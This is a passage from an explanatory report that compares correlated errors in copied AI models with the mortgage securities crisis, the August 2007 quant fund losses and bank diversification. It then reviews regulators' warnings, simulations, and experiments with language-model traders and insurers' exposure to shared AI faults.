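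| Assumption about the bonds | Senior claim, first pool | Middle claim, second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.20, default 5% | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation 0.40, default 5% | A | B |
| Correlation 0.60, default 5% | BBB | C |
| Correlation 0.20, default 7.5% | AAA | BBB |
| Correlation 0.20, default 10% | A | Below the scale |

The middle claim on the second pool lost a quarter of its expected payoff when the correlation was 0.60 instead of 0.20, and half when the chance of default was 10 percent instead of 5. The senior claim on the second pool kept its AAA rating in every row of the table, but fell to B when the chance of default reached 12.5 percent. The simulation leaves out correlation between pools, which a nationwide fall in house prices would create, so it probably understates the danger of pooling twice.

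The table contains two kinds of error. An error in the correlation leaves the average loss on the bonds unchanged, but an error in the chance of default works like the loan model's average bias. It makes the estimate too low for every bond, and adding bonds to the pool does not reduce it.

Investors in mortgage securities suffered because many pools combined loans from the same areas and years, which made defaults more correlated, and because lenders had been accepting weaker borrowers, which made defaults more likely. By 2006, 55 percent of collateralized debt obligations (pooled and layered securities), by value, were backed by other pooled securities, up from 2.6 percent in 1998. In a call with investors in March 2007, the rating agency Fitch said it had assumed in its model that house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year. Fitch said the model would break down completely if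 prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for an extended period.

In 2007, the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31 percent of the claims it had rated on pools of asset-backed securities, including 14 percent of those first rated AAA. Of 30 such claims that the bank Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell from AAA to "junk". By August 2008, an index of BBB-rated mortgage securities had fallen from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents.

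Even a correct rating would have measured how likely a loss was, but not when it would come. Coval and colleagues compare the senior claims with catastrophe bonds, which lose money after a hurricane or an earthquake. Investors can diversify away hurricane risk because it has little to do with the rest of the economy. Senior claims on a large pool fail mainly in a severe recession, when most other investments are losing money too. Pooling had removed the risks of individual borrowers and left a concentrated form of Sharpe's systematic risk, and buyers received far too little extra return for bearing it.

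### Funds that sold together

Some hedge funds try to avoid systematic risk by being market-neutral. They buy shares that their models favour and sell short an equal value of others, borrowing those shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A rise or fall in the market then has little effect on the fund. Many of these funds also hold several hundred positions, so they appear to have diversified away the risks specific to individual companies as well.

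In August 2007, funds that chose shares with quantitative models lost money together. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes heavy losses on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, almost entirely at these funds, although the market as a whole moved little. The losses continued on Thursday, and prices largely reversed on Friday. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had lost 5 to 30 percent so far that month.

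Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage securities. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and those funds then reduced their own holdings, which moved prices further. Borrowing speeds up this process. Suppose a fund has invested $100 million of its own money and $700 million of borrowed money. If its holdings lose 2 percent, it loses $16 million and has $84 million of its own money left. To return to its original ratio of eight dollars invested for each dollar of its own, it has to sell $112 million of its holdings.

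Khandani and Lo (2008) tested this account in a second paper, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*. They simulated five portfolios that chose shares by well-known measures, such as a company's accounting value relative to its market price. By the close on 13 August, all five were within 2 percent of their value on the morning of 8 August. Bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect, so the recovery supports the idea of forced selling. Funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery. Khandani and Lo also found signs that the selling had begun in July, and that traders who normally profit by buying from hurried sellers began withdrawing money on 8 August.

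They had no access to the funds' own records and call their conclusions tentative. If they are right, the common factor was the strategy the funds shared. Each fund could see that its positions had little correlation with the market, but not how many other funds held the same positions.

### Banks that become alike

Diversification can also make banks more alike. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, shows that diversifying makes banks individually safer but more likely to fail together. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, set out the formulas of Wagner's model. In the model, two banks each hold one asset. The assets are independent, and the final value of each is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum, which we set at $100 million. A bank fails if its assets are worth less than $10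 million. The banks can exchange parts of their assets, and if they exchange half, their portfolios become identical.

The table applies the formulas to four cases. For the last column, we assume that the failure of one bank alone costs the economy $1 billion and the failure of both costs $10 billion.

| Share exchanged | A given bank fails | Both fail | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0% | $280 million |
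| A tenth | 5.6% | 1.1% | $200 million |
| A quarter | 2.7% | 1.3% | $160 million |
| Half | 2.0% | 2.0% | $200 million |

A bank that considers only its own survival will exchange half. The economy does better if banks stop at a quarter, because going from a quarter to half makes each bank only slightly safer and raises the chance of a double failure by 50%. If a double failure cost less than $4 billion, however, exchanging half would be the best of the four options. How much diversification is too much therefore depends on how much worse it is for banks to fail together than separately. Wagner's result does not mean that diversification is harmful in general.

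Cadenas and colleagues object that the verdict also depends on how regulators measure risk. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank has only a small, specified chance of exceeding. If both banks exchange the same share, their combined assets do not change, so the chance that these fall below $20 million is 2 percent in every row of the table. By this measure of the whole system, diversification does no harm. But the measure treats the two banks as if they had merged, and a healthy bank does not automatically pay a failing one's debts. The banks' combined assets can stay the same while their failures become more concentrated, much as wrong rejections did when ten employers shared a model.

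Similar holdings are also less dangerous if banks have enough capital to absorb their losses. The Cleveland Fed's *Asset Commonality in US Banks and Financial Stability* (2019) reviewed the holdings and capital of the largest US banks and concluded that the risk of contagion through similar assets was probably limited at the time.

### Where the comparison with copied models holds

Copied AI models, like these investments, have hidden common factors. House prices linked mortgages that seemed unrelated, and a shared strategy linked funds that had removed their exposure to the market. Training data, later training and instructions can link the errors of AI models in the same way, and ordinary cases may not reveal the link. For example, if two models both do badly on self-employed loan applicants, testing them only on salaried applicants will make their errors look more independent than they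 are. A bank that wants to know whether a second model is a useful check should therefore test both on unusual applications too.

Using several models that differ mainly in name, like the nearly identical ones from Google and Writer, or in their assigned persona, is like holding the sixty railway securities. But investors can spot the overlap more easily than buyers of models can, because industry is a reasonable guide to which shares will fall together, whereas a model's company was a poor guide to shared errors in Kohli's panel. Investors can also calculate correlations from published prices, while the buyer of a model needs correct answers to a large number of cases to measure shared errors.

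In both finance and AI, someone can gain by joining the crowd while others bear part of the harm. Wagner (2009), in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation*, points out that a bank's choice of assets determines whether it gets into trouble at the same time as other banks, and that simultaneous trouble is worse for all of them. An employer that adopts the most widely used hiring model may get more accurate rankings, but an applicant whom the model underrates loses one more chance to be judged differently. Competition adds to the pressure to join the crowd. In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, said "we're still dancing", even though he acknowledged that the boom in cheap credit would end.

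### Where it breaks down

The main difference is that systematic risk can go either way. It is variation around an expected return, so good years can make up for bad ones. If years are independent and the diversified portfolio has a volatility of 20 percent, its average annual return over 25 years has a standard deviation of 4 percent. The loan model's $50 overcharge always goes in the same direction, so it still averages $50 after 25 years. The 20 percent floor therefore corresponds to the model's shared case error, which can also go either way and can cancel across different cases.

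The average bias is more like an annual fee. A fund that charges 1 percent takes $10,000 a year from every million dollars, no matter how many stocks it holds. The rating agencies' errors are a closer match, because a few agencies judged thousands of securities and many investors relied on the ratings instead of checking for themselves. In May 2008, Moody's acknowledged that a bug in one of its models had led it to wrongly rate billions of dollars of securities AAA. Rating more securities with that model would have produced more mistakes in the same direction.

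Investors also expect to be paid for systematic risk. In the earlier example, a share with a β of 1 returns an average of five percentage points a year more than the riskless asset, or $500 on an investment of $10,000. Borrowers who pay $50 too much get nothing for it. A bank that saves money by using a model may pass some of the saving on to them, but a larger bias would not increase that benefit. The investor's reward depends on knowing about the risk and being free to refuse it. Buyers of senior mortgage claims did not know how much systematic risk they held, so their position was closer to the borrowers'.

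Markets can amplify a common shock, but a biased model usually doesn't. When one fund sells, prices fall and other funds lose money, so the total loss can grow faster than the number of funds. When one copy of a model overcharges a borrower, the correct price of another borrower's loan doesn't change, so the total overcharge grows only in proportion to the number of loans. An exception can occur if a model values a house too highly and the house sells at that price, because the sale may become evidence for the next valuation. However, prices that forced selling has pushed down may recover within days, as they did in August 2007, whereas a borrower who has signed a loan keeps paying the higher rate.

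The owner of an AI model can correct it for everyone at once, and a bank can refund the borrowers it has overcharged. The mortgage pools could not be fixed this way. By mid-2007, there were 37,000 structured securities with the top rating in the United States alone, and a better rating model would not have changed the mortgages in them. For future ratings, Coval and colleagues recommend treating the chance of default and the correlation between defaults as uncertain instead of relying on one estimate of each. They expect that far fewer securities would then qualify for AAA.

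## Shared AI models in markets and insurance

In some settings, copied AI models directly create correlated financial risks, because the copies price credit, recommend shares to clients, or cause losses that an insurer has to pay. Financial authorities have begun to warn of the consequences but have little data, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and small experiments.

### What the authorities warn of

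The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) contains the official warning closest to the loan model example. In it, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warns that if many firms build on the same open-source model components or data, an unnoticed error or bias could lead them to "misprice and misallocate credit". When the losses appear, several large banks could suffer at once and cut their lending. The committee compares this to 2008, when a shared mispricing of risk helped to fuel a debt bubble.

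An average bias in a shared model can make every bank that uses it underestimate its losses. Suppose ten banks each lend £100 billion and recover half of any loan that defaults. If their models all estimate the yearly chance of default at 2.0 percent when it is really 2.5 percent, each bank underestimates its losses by £250 million a year.

The committee also warns that trading firms with similar models may take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. On the other hand, it says better risk management could leave fewer firms forced to sell, and more personalised investment products could make portfolios less alike. In April 2025 the committee described banks' use of AI in credit risk as still in its infancy, and autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. Private investors have adopted AI quickly since then. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors cited by Kohli,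 62 percent used AI tools for investment decisions.

Neither the Bank nor its international counterparts can yet measure how alike these models' decisions are. Firms use AI internally, and the Bank acknowledges that the effects may not show up in the market data it usually monitors. The Financial Stability Board surveyed the national authorities whose work it coordinates for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Most of the 28 that responded collected data on how much financial firms use AI, though their definitions of AI differed. Few collected anything on whether AI makes firms trade alike, and some of those only asked firms to rank the danger of herding against other risks. The Board lists market correlations among the vulnerabilities "particularly difficult to monitor".

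US regulators revised their main guidance on financial models in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents.

### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the source of the earlier usage figures, Kohli simulates a stock market in which AI advisers manage part of the money. Each adviser has opinions about 20 large US companies. Part of each opinion is common to all AI providers, part is specific to one provider, and part reflects the client's circumstances. Daily returns come from real share prices between 1990 and 2022, and the advisers' trades then push prices further up or down.

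Many of the simulated clients also have automatic rules to protect them. Half have a limit on volatility, and three in ten have a rule that halves their shareholdings after a 15 percent loss. A volatility limit works by a simple formula:

fraction of normal holdings = target volatility / current volatility, up to a maximum of 1

If the volatility target is 12 percent and volatility rises from 12 to 16 percent, the client keeps three quarters of their shares and sells the rest. Every client with this rule sells at about the same time, regardless of how their adviser's model rates the companies.

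Shared opinions, by contrast, shift money between stocks. If a million clients' advisers all prefer Microsoft to Ford, they sell Ford to buy Microsoft and the two prices move apart, but about as much money stays in the stock market. This explains why, in Kohli's study, making the models more diverse did not reduce selling across the whole market. The table shows how each remedy changed the fall caused by the advisers' trades in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods, with advisers managing 5 percent of the market.

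| Remedy | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Opinions much more specific to each client | +6% (±3) |
| Large random errors added to each adviser's opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A temporary cap on trading after heavy flows | −35% (±4) |
| Different limits and thresholds for different clients | −52% (±6) |
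| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The random errors also made advisers trade far more often, which left clients worse off by the equivalent of about 2.3 percentage points of return a year.

Kohli concludes that the remedy for market-wide selling is to disperse the automatic rules, and the remedy for crowding into particular shares is diverse models and personal advice. The simulation supports the first conclusion better than the second. When advisers had strong opinions, more personal advice reduced price distortions between individual shares by 15 percent, but ten equal providers reduced them by only 5 percent (±3). When advisers had ordinary opinions, the three changes to the automatic rules reduced these distortions by 24 percent, more than either remedy aimed at opinions.

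Having more providers does limit the damage when only one of them goes wrong. Kohli gave advisers false bad news for five days. When the news reached only a dominant provider with 80 percent of clients, the market fell by up to 1.05 percent. When it reached only one of ten equal providers, the fall was 0.19 percent. When it reached all providers, the market fell by about 1.2 percent, whether one provider dominated or ten were equal.

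Selling rules can also feed on themselves. Suppose every 1 percent fall in prices triggers sales that push prices down by another κ percent. An initial fall then grows to

total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

A 1 percent fall becomes 1.25 percent if κ is 0.2 and 5 percent if κ is 0.8. In Kohli's main simulation, the spiral weakens as it goes on because doubling an order less than doubles its effect on the price. Even so, in a replay of the 2020 crash, advisers with 10 percent of the market deepened a fall of about 40 percent by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, they did not lower the lowest point, because they had sold early and bought again before prices reached it.

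The simulated advisers follow formulas and are not language models, and the simulation has no professional traders to buy what the advisers sell too cheaply. Kohli also had to assume how much of the market the advisers manage and how many clients have automatic rules. Those assumptions affect the percentages in the table but not the distinction between moving money among shares and taking it out of the market.

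### The models that place the orders

Kohli weights each model by its share of users. But a model affects prices only when it trades, and some models trade more often than others. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, created markets with 15 AI traders, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral model families, and varied only the wording of a company announcement.

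When a company's layoff announcement gave only the facts, the Mistral traders placed an order at 14 percent of their opportunities. When it also gave explanations, they placed one at 75 percent. Their share of all orders in that round rose from 17.5 to 57.4 percent, although they made up a third of the traders in both cases. Over 30 markets with each wording, all the traders together placed 54 more sell orders than buy orders after the factual announcement, and 55 more buy orders than sell orders after the one with explanations.

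Opposite biases therefore cancel only if both models trade. Suppose one model values shares 4 percent too high, another values them 4 percent too low, and each has half the users. If a headline makes the optimistic model trade three times as often as the other, the average order is based on a valuation 2 percent too high. A concentration index based on installed models also misses differences in how much each model trades. The index was 0.33 for the models installed in these markets, but at least 0.42 for the orders that followed the explanatory announcement.

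A change in which models trade can leave the balance of buy and sell orders almost unchanged. In another announcement, about a company issuing shares to raise money, a change in wording raised Qwen's share of orders by 48 percentage points and lowered Llama's by 61. The model families' reactions offset each other, so sell orders exceeded buy orders by 29 with one wording and 26 with the other.

Li and Bandyopadhyay then registered a test in advance, with six new announcements and 1,500 pairs of markets for each. Each announcement had two versions with the same facts, but one added a favourable and an unfavourable comment. On average the comments shifted 21 percent of the active decisions from one family to another, and 14 percent when the researchers repeated the test with different wording. The same families gained both times in only three of the six cases, so a regulator could not correct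 for the effect by learning once which models react most.

All three models were small. The added comments also made the announcements longer, which may explain part of the effect. The shares had no known true value, so the experiment cannot show whether the shift made prices less accurate.

### Three models that nearly always said buy

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected live daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three models gave a buy or sell call on the same stock on the same day. All three calls were to buy in 97.0 percent of these cases in calm markets and in 95.6 percent after a fall in the market.

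The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote correctly predicted the direction of the price over roughly the next month 59.9 percent of the time. Three independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right 64.9 percent of the time.

The correlation adds little to the fact that the models' answer was nearly always "buy". Two investors who buy every share without reading anything are right and wrong on the same occasions, so their errors have a correlation of 1. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the models share a bias toward buying, but not that they reason in the same way.

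The figure of 97 percent also leaves out every occasion when a model recommended holding, so an investor who followed all three models would have seen more disagreement than it suggests. Gemini made 685 calls to buy or sell, and on most of those occasions at least one of the other two models made neither call. DeepSeek made 205 calls to sell, more than a quarter of its total, mostly on days when at least one other model made no call to buy or sell. The share of DeepSeek's calls that were to buy dropped sharply as the market fell in the autumn, while Claude's stayed high every month.

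Whether the lean was a mistake is also uncertain. In calm markets, 53 percent of the stocks' monthly returns were positive, and the unanimous buy calls were right 62 percent of the time. But over all their calls in calm markets, including those on days when another model made none, Claude and Gemini were right slightly less than half the time. The data cover one list of stocks and one sharp fall, which is too little to settle the question. Zhang also developed a trading strategy on the same data, so its profits are weak evidence that it would work again, but the count of unanimous calls does not depend on it.

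Of Zhang's own 833 calls, 830 were to buy. DeepSeek would have made more calls to sell in Zhang's place, which makes it harder to blame the lean toward buying on AI. However, one person's calls don't show how investors in general behave.

### Whether AI traders herd

Some experiments suggest that AI traders could make markets less prone to crowding. Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy the trades they see. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of people. Li and Bandyopadhyay report that the models relied more on their private information and herded less than the finance professionals in the original study.

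This is good news about one cause of correlated trading, but it doesn't address another. Professionals who herd start with different information and become alike by watching one another, whereas copies of a model can be alike before any of them trades. A herding experiment gives each trader separate private information, so a trader who relies on it acts differently from the rest. But if a million copies read the same headline, they may all buy even if each relies entirely on its own reading and none of them herds.

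Models also sometimes copy other people's judgement instead of relying on their own. Ren and colleagues describe a study called Fin-Bias, in which models largely copied the analyst's rating in the report they were reading, even when the rating was fake. A widely read rating could therefore move many models in the same direction, including models from different companies. Ren and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested whether models in live markets rely more on their own judgement or on ratings like these. A study that Zhang cites found that orders for shares in hard-to-read firms became more one-sided after the launch of ChatGPT. Investors who consulted the same model would produce that pattern, but the timing is only indirect evidence that they did.

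### One fault and thousands of claims

Insurers depend on the law of large numbers even more directly than investors do. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance per year of an AI error that costs $100,000. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $1 million, so the insurer can be fairly sure that $13 million will cover a year's claims.

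If all 10,000 businesses instead use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that affects them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year with a fault. Even a correlation of 0.01 between businesses raises the standard deviation of the insurer's yearly cost from $1 million to about $10 million, according to the same design-effect formula used for correlated judges.

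*The AI Resilience Challenge*, published by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen on 23 November 2026, identifies two dangers, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). Concentration risk comes from dependence on the same supplier, whose failure can stop many businesses at once. Correlation risk arises when different systems keep running but make similar bad decisions, because they learned from similar data or use similar logic. An insurer that spread its policies over many industries and AI suppliers would reduce its concentration risk, but could still face a cluster of claims from correlation risk.

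Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* ranks correlated failures across similar systems among the AI risks that are hardest to measure. It adds that a risk has to be understood and attributable before anyone can insure it. Attribution is difficult when a bank, a software vendor and a model developer all contributed to the same decision, and the Bank of England likewise expects disputes over who is liable. Zurich's report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with the company's own executives, so it shows what people in the industry worry about. It does not estimate how often such failures happen or what they would cost.

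A small, steady bias poses a further difficulty because the harm builds up slowly but the claims can arrive together. A borrower who paid $50 too much is unlikely to notice, let alone sue. But if an audit later reveals the loan model's bias, a million borrowers may claim at once, along with the customers of every other bank that used the model.

The amount the insurer owes can then depend on how the policy counts claims. Suppose the bank must pay the first $100,000 of each claim. If every overcharge is a separate claim, the insurer pays nothing and the bank pays the full $50 million. If the policy treats all the overcharges as one claim because they have one cause, the insurer pays $49.9 million, or the policy's limit if that is lower. An insurer can avoid the question by excluding AI errors from its policies, but the whole loss then falls on the bank, or on the borrowers if the bank cannot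 pay.
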